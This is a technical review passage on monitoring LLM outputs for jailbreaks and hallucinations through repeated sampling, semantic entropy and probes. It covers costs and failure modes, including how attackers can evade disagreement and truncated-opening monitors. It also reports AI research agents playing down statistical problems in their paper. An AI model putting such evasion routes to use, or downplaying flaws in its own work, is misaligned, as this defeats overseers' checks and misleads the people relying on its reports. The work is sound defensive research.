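Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B, as did Angell and colleagues. In one study, three responses usually gave the same majority verdict as 20. In the other, 10,000 responses contained at least one harmful answer for 74% of requests. These results can both be right, because the majority verdict on a request can be very stable even if the model occasionally gives a harmful answer. The table shows this for requests that the model usually handles safely.

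| Harm rate | Majority of 3 is harmless | At least one of 3 is harmful | At least one of 10,000 is harmful | Harmful answers if users send it a million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 78% | 66% | ~100% | 300,000 |
| 1% | ~100% | 3% | ~100% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | ~100% | 0.3% | ~100% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | ~100% | 0.03% | 63% | 100 |

Three generations are therefore enough to find a model's usual answer to most requests, but not to show that a request is safe.

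Luo and Gowda's suggestion that three generations capture most of the observable vulnerability is harder to defend. In their smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, Angell and colleagues drew 100 samples per request and found harm for 11% of requests, about a seventh of the share found with 10,000. With three samples, they would have found harm for even fewer requests. As safety training improves, a small sample will reveal a smaller share of the harm that remains.

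Drawing 10,000 generations for every prompt a monitor screens would multiply the cost of serving the model by about 10,000, so large samples are better suited to testing a fixed set of requests before release. Angell and colleagues show how to apply such a test to new requests. If a share F of the tested requests have harm rates at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that limit is 1 − F^n. With F = 99%, this gives 63% for 100 new requests. Their forecasts for unseen requests were accurate, but they divided the 7,725 rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" requests had close variants among the tested ones. This made the test easier than forecasting for real users, who will ask about things that no one included in the test.

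### What judge errors do to rare-harm estimates

Judge errors matter more as harm becomes rarer. A judge with a recall of 50% would halve an estimated harm rate of one in 10,000, which matters little if only the order of magnitude is needed. But a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would raise the estimate to about 11 in 10,000, and ten of every 11 flags would be false. More samples would not correct this, because the estimate converges on the rate at which the judge flags answers rather than the true harm rate. By the rule of three, confirming a false alarm rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless answers with no flags.

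Even a very low false alarm rate could have produced a large part of the results of Angell and colleagues. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000 would flag 18% of requests even if the model never produced a harmful answer, which is the entire figure for Olmo 3 7B. A rate of one in 7,400 would produce the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, the same judge scored both models, and at that rate it would have flagged about 74% of Olmo's requests too. False alarms alone can explain the Llama result only if the judge wrongly flagged Llama's answers at least six or seven times as often as Olmo's.

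Judges' error rates differ between models, so this possibility is hard to dismiss. The human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected responses with the same StrongREJECT judge, at effectively the same threshold, and found that many of its flags were wrong. Some of those responses came from repeatedly sampling Llama 3.1 8B with unmodified harmful requests, much as Angell and colleagues did. These were among the hardest to judge, and on a balanced set of them a different judge agreed with the human labels only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible but report no human check of the flagged answers, so the 74% is better read as the share of requests that the judge flagged at least once.

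There is also evidence that repeated sampling finds real harm. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected its success rates for false alarms, using labelled answers from runs in which the judge had flagged only one sample, since those flags seemed most likely to be wrong. The corrected rates were substantially lower in some settings, but repeated sampling remained much more effective than a single attempt. Most successful runs contained several harmful answers, so one false flag rarely decided the result. A false flag matters more for requests with harm rates near one in 10,000, because even 10,000 samples will usually contain only one or two harmful answers.

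Importance sampling is especially sensitive to false alarms. In the earlier example with 500 samples, the proposal model refuses less often than the target, so the average weight of a harmless answer is slightly above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such answer, it adds about 1.1/500, or 0.22%, to the estimate, which is 22 times the true harm rate of 0.01%. The 50 harmful answers have weights of only 0.001, so together they add less than a twentieth as much as the single mistake.

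The answers that matter most are few enough for people to read. For about 232 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the judge flagged at least one answer, so a reviewer could check one flagged answer per request in a few days. If that answer is harmless, the reviewer can check the next flagged answer to the same request. With importance sampling, it makes sense to start with the flagged answers that have the largest weights.

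## Monitors that measure disagreement between generations

Disagreement monitors score a prompt only by how much the model's answers to it differ, which makes them attractive when no reliable detector exists. The theory is that answers vary when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or when its safety training only partly covers the request. These monitors normally need at least two answers. Probes that predict disagreement from the model's activations can work from one, but a monitor that sees only text cannot use them.

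The k answers are a sample of the replies the model might give. The score estimates how spread out the full distribution of replies is, so its accuracy depends on how well the sample represents that distribution.

Most of the research concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. There is less evidence on jailbreaks, and it is less encouraging.

### How semantic entropy works

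The best-known disagreement score is semantic entropy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate it. The monitor first has the model answer the same question k times. It then groups the answers by meaning, using a smaller language model to check whether one answer implies another, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, it computes the entropy, −Σ q_i log₂ q_i, where q_i is the share of answers in group i.

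Two answers go in the same group only if each implies the other, which separates vague answers from specific ones. Asked where the Eiffel Tower is, a model might reply "It's in Paris" or "The tower stands in Paris". These imply each other, so they go in the same group. "It's in France" follows from both but implies neither, so it goes in a separate group.

Suppose a model is asked ten times where a minor poet was born, and it answers Lyon five times, Paris three times and Marseille twice. The entropy of these answers is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 1.49 bits. Ten identical answers would have an entropy of zero, and ten different cities would have one of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

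The score applies to the question rather than to any particular answer. McCabe and colleagues generated the answer to be checked in a separate run at a temperature of 0.1, and computed the score from answers generated at a temperature of 1. A user who is told "Marseille" and a user who is told "Lyon" would therefore get the same warning, even if one answer is right.

### Why small samples make a model look too consistent

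If the true probabilities of the three cities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the true entropy is 1.49 bits. With three draws, all three give the same city 16% of the time, and the score is zero, as if the model always gave the same answer. Exactly two agree 66% of the time, which gives 0.92 bits. All three cities appear 18% of the time, and the score is then slightly too high, at 1.58 bits. The average score is 0.89 bits, which is 40% too low.

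| Draws | Average score (true value 1.49 bits) | Chance of a zero score | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 38% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 16% | 3 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 3% | 10 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 0.1% | 45 |
| 100 | 1.47 | ~0% | 4,950 |

The simple estimate tends to be too low, partly because small samples often miss the rarer answers, and a missing answer adds nothing to the sum. Even when every answer appears, chance usually makes their shares of the sample differ from the true probabilities, which on average also lowers the estimated entropy.

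A standard correction adds (M − 1)/(2k ln 2) bits, where M is the number of possible meanings and k is the number of draws. *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) uses it for the entropy of animal signals, where small samples cause the same problem. In the example, M is 3 and the correction for ten draws is 0.14 bits, close to the actual shortfall of 0.16. For three draws it is 0.48 bits, compared with a shortfall of 0.59. But M is unknown when a monitor is running. Replacing it with the number of meanings in the sample gives three identical answers a correction of zero, although that is when the estimate is furthest from the truth.

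Ten draws can also be too few. McCabe and colleagues consider a simple model in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely as the most common, and so on. In this model, if there are more than four meanings, ten draws will on average miss at least one.

A monitor can still be a good detector when its scores are too low. If every prompt's score were 40% too low, the operator could lower the threshold by 40% and flag the same prompts. But chance affects some prompts more than others, and a small sample allows very few distinct scores. Two draws can give only zero or one bit, and three draws can give only three values, so many prompts tie. The threshold also has to change with the budget, because a prompt can exceed 1.6 bits with ten draws but never with three.

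The grouping step can require comparing every pair of answers. Because k answers form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, doubling the budget roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Each comparison takes two checks, one in each direction, so ten answers can require 45 comparisons and 90 checks. A monitor can reduce the number by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Ten answers with the same meaning then need nine comparisons, though ten with different meanings still need all 45. Generating the answers usually costs more than comparing them. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, found that collecting the evidence a detector uses often accounts for most of its cost.

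### Correcting for meanings that the sample missed

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the diversity of a forest from a sample that has missed the rare species. They use the number of species that appeared exactly once as a sign of how many are missing. If n₁ meanings appear exactly once among k answers, the chance that the next answer will have a new meaning is roughly n₁/k. The Chao-Shen estimator, which comes from ecology, multiplies each observed share by C = 1 − n₁/k to make room for the missing meanings. It also divides each term by the chance that a meaning with that share would appear in the sample at all:

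−Σ C q_i log₂(C q_i) / [1 − (1 − C q_i)^k]

If three draws give Lyon, Lyon and Paris, the simple estimate is 0.92 bits and the corrected estimate is 1.54, much closer to the true value of 1.49. If all three give Lyon, n₁ is zero and the corrected estimate is still zero. If all three differ, C is zero and the formula is undefined.

McCabe and colleagues propose a hybrid estimator that also works when every answer is different. It replaces C with an estimate that accounts for how strongly the answers imply one another. They tested it on five models and four sets of questions, treating the semantic entropy of 100 answers as the true value. With ten answers, the hybrid had a smaller mean squared error than the simple and Chao-Shen estimators for all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, the errors were 1.68 for the simple estimator, 1.06 for Chao-Shen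 and 0.80 for the hybrid. The reference values are probably also a little low, because they come from a finite sample.

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) presents a newer method for estimating the missing share, the total probability of the meanings absent from the sample. It finds a value m such that, if the sample had missed meanings with a total probability of m, a typical sample of the same size would also miss about m. In simulations with ten draws, this reduced the typical error of the simple estimate by about 65% when there were between 20 and 50 equally likely meanings, and by about a quarter when there were ten or fewer.

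These gains in accuracy hardly improved the detection of wrong answers. McCabe and Huang compared the estimators on five language models and six sets of questions. SENECA and four older corrections all detected wrong answers better than the original versions of semantic entropy, but these five methods' average ROC-AUCs were within about 0.0006 of one another. The best method estimated how many different meanings the model could produce, rather than entropy. McCabe and colleagues had also found that two estimates of this number ranked above every version of semantic entropy they tested.

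Operators using semantic entropy therefore have good reason to adopt one of the corrections, which need no extra generations, but little reason to worry about which one. A detector only has to rank prompts correctly, and even a perfect measurement of disagreement would rank some wrongly because disagreement is an imperfect sign of error.

### A Bayesian estimator that needs fewer generations

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, treat the probabilities of the different meanings as unknown and update a belief about them after each answer. The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Suppose there are K possible meanings, and meaning j has appeared c_j times. The belief is then

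Dirichlet(α + c_1, …, α + c_K)

The constant α works like a number of imaginary earlier answers for each meaning. It stops the estimator from treating an unseen meaning as impossible. With a_j = α + c_j and A as the sum of the a_j, the expected entropy is

ψ(A + 1) − Σ (a_j / A) ψ(a_j + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Dividing the result by ln 2 converts it to bits. For example, with α = 1 and three possible meanings, three identical answers give an expected entropy of 1.05 bits, and ten identical answers give 0.68. The simple estimate is zero in both cases, even though three matching answers are much weaker evidence of consistency than ten.

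K is unknown in practice, so Ciosek and colleagues count how many meanings appear for a separate set of 200 training prompts, then average the estimate over the plausible values of K.

They also use the probability that the model assigned to each text it produced, which is the product of its token probabilities. The probability of a meaning must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct texts seen with that meaning. If the model gave the text "Lyon" a probability of 0.9, the estimator rules out every distribution in which that meaning has a probability below 0.9. With three possible meanings, the entropy can then be at most 0.57 bits. A single generation can therefore be informative, so this method, unlike most, works to some extent with k = 1.

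A monitor that receives only text cannot use this information. The information would also be less useful for the long answers that many harmful requests elicit. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability below one in a billion, which is almost no help in judging how common its meaning is.

The number of generations can vary between prompts. The software keeps sampling answers until the posterior variance of the entropy is low enough. (The paper prints the inequality for this rule the wrong way round, but the accompanying explanation makes the rule clear.) Prompts whose entropy is easy to estimate get few generations, which leaves more for the difficult ones.

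With this method, Ciosek and colleagues matched the detection quality of the original semantic entropy using 59% as many generations, averaged across datasets. Their experiments covered three models and four sets of factual questions and arithmetic problems. Farquhar and colleagues originally used ten generations per prompt, so the same saving would reduce the average to about six. The table shows ROC-AUC for detecting wrong answers at two fixed budgets, averaged over the four sets.

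| Model | Simple estimate, k = 2 | Simple estimate, k = 5 | Bayesian, k = 2 | Bayesian, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The Bayesian estimator with two generations did almost as well as the simple one with five. Going from two to five raised the simple estimator's average from 0.68 to 0.76, but the Bayesian estimator's only from 0.75 to 0.78. How much extra generations help therefore depends heavily on how well the monitor uses the first few. A text-only monitor would probably save fewer generations, because part of the Bayesian estimator's advantage comes from the token probabilities.

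Asking the model whether its own answer is true can take less compute than comparing generations, but it is unreliable. On Mistral, this method averaged 0.73, the same as the Bayesian estimator with two generations. On Llama 2, it was worse than guessing on all four sets of questions.

### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023), an early defence against jailbreaks, compares the model's responses to slightly different versions of a prompt. It targets attacks that add a string of odd-looking characters to a harmful request. An automated search finds a string that makes the model comply, but changing a few of its characters often stops it from working. SmoothLLM therefore randomly changes some characters in each of several copies of the prompt and runs the model on every copy. It then takes a majority vote on whether the responses are jailbroken and returns a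 response that agrees with the majority.

Extra copies help only if the alterations usually stop the attack from working. If each altered copy has a 30% chance of eliciting harm, a majority of nine will be harmful only 10% of the time. If the chance is 70%, a majority will be harmful 90% of the time, so voting does worse than a single copy. An attack written in ordinary language, such as a role-playing scenario, may still work after a few typing errors and so fall into the second case.

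Majority voting is a poor rule for an audit because it hides rare harm. SmoothLLM uses it to choose one answer to deliver, and when most of the responses are refusals, delivering a refusal is the safe choice. The vote is poor evidence about the original prompt because SmoothLLM alters the wording, which can change the harm rate.

### What NegBLEURT Forest measures

*NegBLEURT Forest*, a November 2025 paper, started from the idea that successful jailbreaks produce less consistent responses than failed ones. Its data set contains 161 harmful prompts, with hand-made labels showing which attacks succeeded. The researchers also altered the prompts by inserting, replacing or swapping parts of the text, at six levels from 1% to 25%. They drew ten responses for each version and measured how similar each response was to the other nine. If S is the similarity between two responses, the consistency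 score for a prompt is the highest average that any response achieves:

max over i of (1/9) Σ S(R_i, R_j), summed over the other nine responses

The choice of similarity measure, S, mattered a great deal. A common measure that compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's content, could not separate successful attacks from failed ones, possibly because "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" have similar embeddings. NegBLEURT, a similarity model designed to notice negation, separated them much better. The two groups' scores still overlapped, however, and the researchers concluded that consistency alone was not a sufficient test.

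The final detector works differently, and the paper's formula for its verdict needs only one response. The detector picks out the sentence that most resembles a refusal or apology and compares it with about 50 typical refusals. The Isolation Forest algorithm is then used to check whether the response is an outlier. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and an unusual item tends to end up alone after only a few splits. An operator could run the detector on several responses, but each verdict would still depend on how far that response departs from a refusal, not on how much the responses differ from one another.

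The results are therefore no evidence that sampling ten responses improves detection. The table gives these results for the 161 unaltered prompts. JailGuard, an earlier method, does look for disagreement, but between responses to altered copies of a prompt.

| Detector | Llama 2 7B: recall | Llama 2 7B: precision | Gemma 2 9B: recall | Gemma 2 9B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegBLEURT Forest | 100% | 82% | 100% | 80% |
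| Based on SmoothLLM | 9% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| JailGuard | 8% | 67% | 42% | 93% |
| Matching stock phrases | 12% | 26% | 94% | 75% |

NegBLEURT Forest detected every successful attack on both models. The SmoothLLM detector was nearly perfect on Gemma but almost useless on Llama, and JailGuard missed most of the successful attacks on both. The researchers had to choose the settings for the other methods themselves, and they note that JailGuard is hard to reproduce. Its original developers might therefore have obtained better results.

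The paper's results on altered prompts are not directly comparable across methods, because the methods must have been scored on different responses or different labels. For Gemma with 25% of the text swapped, the paper reports that NegBLEURT Forest did far better than the SmoothLLM detector. But the published accuracy, precision and recall fit 161 prompts only if NegBLEURT Forest was scored against 84 successful attacks and the other methods against 36. On the unaltered prompts, the implied numbers of successful attacks agree almost exactly.

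False alarms are a more serious problem for anyone screening live traffic. Judging by its precision, NegBLEURT Forest wrongly flagged 17 of 85 failed attacks on Llama and 16 of 96 on Gemma. It could do much worse on harmless prompts, because a useful answer such as a cake recipe would stand out among 50 refusals just as a recipe for a poison would. The experiment could not measure how often this happens because all 161 prompts were harmful, but the simplified version that Luo and Gowda tested did raise many false alarms.

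### When the model is consistent

A disagreement monitor cannot detect a model that behaves the same way every time, however many generations it samples. Suppose the monitor sorts answers into two groups, refusals and harmful answers. The table shows, for different harm rates, the true entropy and the chance that k generations include at least one answer of each kind.

| Harm rate | True entropy (bits) | Any disagreement, k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
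|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 48% | 89% | ~100% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 75% | 99.8% | ~100% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom half of the table mirrors the top half, so a prompt that elicits harm 99% of the time gets the same score as one that elicits it 1% of the time. Extra generations bring the score closer to the true entropy, but for the most dangerous prompts the true entropy is close to zero. Corrections for small samples do not solve this. McCabe and Huang point out that when all the answers share one meaning, SENECA gives zero, just as the simple estimate does. The Bayesian estimator starts above zero but falls as identical answers accumulate.

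Using finer groups would create a different problem, because many harmless prompts would trigger the monitor. Under strict mutual entailment, two sets of harmful instructions that differ in detail would count as different meanings, so a prompt that always elicits harm could get a high score. But so could a request for a bedtime story or a holiday plan, since those responses also differ in detail. The score would then mostly measure how open-ended the request is.

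The same problem affects factual questions. McCabe and colleagues caution that models can be confidently wrong, and that varied answers are not always a sign of error. For example, one of their question sets has 131 questions with many acceptable answers, up to 722 in one case, so a model could give a different correct answer every time.

### Evidence from false claims

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used 25 answers per prompt to measure how much the signal weakens for false claims that follow other false claims. Four Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and another model with web search identified the unsupported claims. For each of these claims, a language model judged whether each of the 25 answers supported it, contradicted it or did neither. The claim's score was the entropy of the verdicts across the 25 answers, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

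| Model | First false claim in a run | False claims that follow it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

The signal was weaker for most of the errors, since 10,900 were follow-on claims and only 2,858 were first ones. Chakrabarti attributes this weakness to the model treating its first false claim as established and building on it with little uncertainty. Sampling more generations would probably not close the gap, because with 25 draws and three possible verdicts, the simple estimate should be too low by at most about 0.04 nats, less than half of the gap.

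Chakrabarti overstates the result in describing the detector as blind to the follow-on claims, because about two-thirds of the signal remains. The comparison also leaves out true claims. If their scores were much lower than those of follow-on errors, semantic entropy could detect these errors reasonably well. The scores may also have fallen because later claims are more specific. If hardly any of the other answers mention the topic, nearly every verdict will be "neither" and the entropy will be low, even though the other answers don't repeat the error.

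### The consistency confound in jailbreak detection

The most direct test of semantic entropy on jailbreaks, reported in *The Consistency Confound*, produced very poor results. AI agents did the research and wrote the paper with little human help, as Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. The agents first set out to show that semantic entropy could detect jailbreaks, because they expected a jailbreak to produce a mixture of refusals, hedged answers and compliance, and therefore a high score. When this failed, they changed the project to investigate why.

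The paper tested semantic entropy and simpler measures of variation on Llama and Qwen models, using prompts from JailbreakBench and HarmBench. Semantic entropy missed between 85% and 98% of the cases it was supposed to flag, and the simpler measures did better. Between 73% and 97% of the misses happened because the model gave nearly the same refusal every time, so the monitor classified the prompt as safe. The paper calls this the consistency confound and argues that better safety training makes it worse, because refusals become more uniform.

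These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the experiment apparently labelled prompts as harmful or harmless regardless of how the model responded. A harmful request that the model refused every time therefore counted as a miss, although the model produced nothing harmful. An operator who wants to find prompts that can elicit harm would be right to pass most of those prompts. The experiment is good evidence that semantic entropy cannot recognise a harmful request, but much weaker evidence of how often semantic entropy would miss a successful jailbreak.

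The exact percentages may also be unreliable. The agents grouped answers by comparing embeddings instead of testing for mutual entailment, and the results were very sensitive to the threshold for grouping two answers. According to Trehan and Chopra, people had to identify meaningless outputs and statistical problems that the agents had played down. The confound does not depend on these details, since any measure of disagreement gives identical refusals a low score.

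Disagreement between generations can give an operator reason to look more closely at a prompt, but agreement does not justify clearing it. A monitor that relied on disagreement would also reward attackers for improving their prompts, a risk listed in the agents' original plan. An attacker who raises a prompt's harm rate from 50% to 99% nearly doubles its usefulness, while the chance that ten generations show any disagreement falls from almost 100% to 10%.

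## What extra generations cost and what deployed systems report

The cost of drawing k generations for one prompt has up to four parts: processing the prompt, writing the answers, running the detector on each answer and, in a disagreement monitor, comparing the answers with one another. If the prompt has n tokens and the average answer has m, then

cost(k) = n·a + (k − 1)·n·b + k·m·w + k·D + [k(k − 1)/2]·E

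Here a is the cost of processing a prompt token for the first time, b the cost of reusing that work, w the cost of writing an answer token, D the cost of a detector call and E the cost of comparing two answers. E is zero unless the monitor measures disagreement.

The model can process the prompt once for all k generations. For each prompt token, it computes numbers that it uses when writing later tokens. These numbers depend only on the prompt, so a server can store them and reuse them for every generation, which makes b much smaller than a. Once two generations differ by a single token, however, the model has to compute everything after that point separately for each. Writing is also the slower part, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt together but has to write an answer one token at a time.

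One of the k generations can be the delivered answer, which the operator has to produce anyway. With k = 1, monitoring therefore adds only one detector call.

### A priced example

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing a prompt for five minutes raises its input price to $5 per million tokens, and each later use costs $0.20 per million. An operator could use a much smaller model for the detector. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists one at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

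Suppose the conversation so far, including the operator's instructions to the model, has 5,000 tokens and each answer has 500. The detector reads an answer together with 500 tokens of its own instructions and writes a ten-token verdict. The table gives the cost in dollars of 1,000 such prompts.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing the prompts | 20.0 | 27.0 | 34.0 |
| Writing the answers | 10.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
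| Detector calls | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Total | 30.1 | 57.3 | 135.1 |
| Total without stored prompts | 30.1 | 90.3 | 301.1 |

Checking the delivered answer adds about 0.35% to the cost of serving the model. Three generations add 91%, and ten add 350%. An operator with a million prompts a day would pay about $100, $27,000 and $105,000 extra per day, respectively. Nearly all of the increase is spent on generating answers that no user will see, so an operator could save a lot by generating shorter answers but almost nothing by using a cheaper detector.

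The ratio between the columns depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Providers charge for reasoning as output, so if the model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, ten generations would cost 7.6 times as much as one, compared with 4.5 times in the table. OpenAI also charges five times as much for output as for input on its GPT-6 models, but its price for reused input is a tenth of the normal input price, compared with a twentieth for Opus 5.5. With the token counts in the table, ten generations from GPT-6 Sol would cost 4.8 times as much as one. A developer that serves its own model pays for hardware and electricity instead of paying these prices, but its ratios should be similar if prices roughly follow costs.

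The cost of comparing answers grows much faster than the number of generations. If Haiku checked every pair in both directions, with the same 500 tokens of instructions, the checks would add about $1 per 1,000 prompts at k = 3 and $14 at k = 10. At k = 100 they would add about $1,530, more than the $1,120 for the generations.

Audits that don't need immediate results cost less, because Anthropic halves its prices for requests that it may process later. This discount combines with the one for stored prompts, so sampling ten generations for each of 1,000 prompts could cost as little as $68. But the results arrive too late to stop an answer from reaching a user.

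### Compute and delay

An operator can draw the k generations at the same time or one after another. This choice greatly affects how long the user waits if the monitor holds back the answer until it has a verdict.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured how an NVIDIA B300 data-center chip slows down as it generates more answers at once. They ran a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 1 to 16 users with prompts of about 15,000 tokens. The table applies their measurements to 500-token answers and excludes the time needed to process the prompt.

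| Answers | Wait if written together | Wait if written one by one | Energy if written together, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 s | 4.3 s | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2.0 s | 8.6 s | 3.1 |
| 16 | 3.2 s | 17.2 s | 5.6 |

Generating 16 answers together takes three times as long as generating one, compared with 16 times as long when they are generated one by one. It also uses less energy here, because the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory once per step for all the answers, though it still does 16 times as much arithmetic as for one answer. A busy server already combines many users' requests this way, so extra answers would mostly take capacity from other users. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, a company designing a rival chip, and they used the B300's serving software without special tuning, so a well-tuned server would probably be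 faster.

Parallel sampling has two smaller drawbacks. The monitor must wait for the longest of the k answers, which takes more time than an average one. And a server can reuse a stored prompt only after processing it once, so an operator who sends ten requests at the same time may pay the full input price for all of them.

Sequential sampling saves compute only if the monitor stops early, for example at the first flag under the ANY rule. With a budget of k generations, the expected number is then [1 − (1 − q)^k]/q, where q is the chance that each generation is flagged. In the earlier example of a million prompts a day, a monitor with a budget of ten would average 4.7 generations on the risky prompts (q = 0.188) and 9.6 on the harmless ones (q = 0.01). Since 999 in 1,000 prompts were harmless, stopping early would save about 4% of the compute and make almost every user wait for nine or ten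 answers generated in sequence.

Detector calls add less delay than extra generations. Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that a 14-token verdict took 27 milliseconds on the B300 with a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 39 milliseconds with one of 4 billion. They estimate that their own chip, which exists only as a design, would need about one millisecond. At that speed, it would be practical to check a long answer many times while the model is writing it, but extra generations from the main model would be no faster.

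### Cutting generations short

An operator can also save money by stopping the unseen generations after the first few dozen tokens. Models often refuse in their opening sentence, so a short opening may be enough to tell a refusal from an attempt to answer. In the priced example, one full answer and nine 50-token openings would cost about $54 per 1,000 prompts, slightly less than three full answers.

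A short opening shows much less about whether the answer is harmful. A model may agree to help and then give useless or harmless text, and a judge that looks only for stock refusal phrases would wrongly count this as a jailbreak. An answer can also begin harmlessly and become dangerous later. When training their probe, Cunningham and colleagues did not penalize it for scoring such an opening as harmless, even when the full exchange was harmful.

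The 1,000 greedy completions from Thinking Machines Lab were identical for their first 102 tokens, so the first 50 tokens alone would have shown no variation. With a reasoning model, the first 50 tokens may be part of the reasoning that precedes the answer.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, measured how early probes and text monitors raised an alarm as answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct unfolded. The last column shows how far into the answer the first alarm came, as a median over the harmful answers each monitor caught.

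| Monitor | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, a 4B guard model | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B | 57.5% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Probe with a rolling average | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| Probe with an overall average | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29.1% |

In a 500-token answer, 14.3% is about 70 tokens. If the pattern held at that length, cutting answers off at 50 tokens would make the rolling probe miss more than half of what it otherwise catches, and Qwen3Guard less than half. Qwen3Guard's early alarms may partly reflect the request, since the text monitors read the prompt as well as the answer. An output-based monitor given only the first 17 tokens of an answer, without the prompt, would have less information.

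Sampling only the openings of answers can still be a good use of money if the detector misses harm in them at random. Suppose that cutting answers short halves the detector's recall from 90% to 45% and leaves its false alarm rate at 1%. For prompts with a harm rate of 0.2, one full answer and nine openings would trigger at least one flag 68% of the time, compared with 46% for three full answers at about the same price. The share of harmless prompts flagged would roughly triple, to 9.6%. However, an attacker can make the misses systematic by telling the model to begin with a paragraph of harmless background. Every opening will then look safe, however many the monitor samples.

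### Substitutes that need a single pass

Some methods avoid repeated sampling. A probe on a finished answer replaces the detector, but it gives no information about the other answers the model might have given. Other methods are meant to predict from a single pass what repeated sampling would have shown.

Guan and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much computation it takes to read one answer. On complete answers, Qwen3Guard had a ROC-AUC of 0.996 and the rolling probe 0.971. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation, because the probe reuses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a smaller gap, about 21,000 to one, for a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model instead of a single layer, but that probe also adds almost no computation.

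The difference in accuracy matters more than it appears from the two ROC-AUC values. With thresholds meant to give 1% false alarms on complete answers, the rolling probe caught 92.8% of harmful answers and flagged 6.8% of harmless ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 95.1% and flagged 2.1%. If most traffic is harmless, the probe would raise about three times as many false alarms as Qwen3Guard.

Even the text monitor uses much less compute than another generation. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a 4-billion-parameter guard uses about an eighth as much per token as the 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the answer. An operator with the budget for one extra generation could instead run several different guards on the answer the user will receive. That would improve the check of the delivered answer, but it would not show what else the prompt can elicit.

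In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tried to predict the result of sampling before the model writes anything. They sampled responses, grouped them and computed a version of semantic entropy that takes safety into account. They then trained a small neural network to predict this score from the model's activations, so repeated sampling is needed only when the developer builds the probe. On Llama 3.2 3B, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, the method had a ROC-AUC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7%, and used about a hundredth of the computation of defences that sample repeatedly.

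These results come from one small model, and more than half of the test prompts were harmful. If the probe misclassified 3.3% of harmful prompts and 3.3% of harmless ones, and one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only about 3% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful. An audit requires predicting which harmful requests the model would answer, and a high score for separating harmful requests from harmless ones does not show that the probe can do this.

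Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, present a detector called SENTRY. Its full name includes the words "semantic entropy", but it draws only one response and needs only ten tokens of it. It measures how improbable those tokens were according to the model:

score = −Σ R_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i, and R_i is the token's share of the total importance. The software measures a token's importance by removing the token and checking how much the meaning of the sentence changes. The method is based on the idea that a jailbreak puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, where it is less sure of each word.

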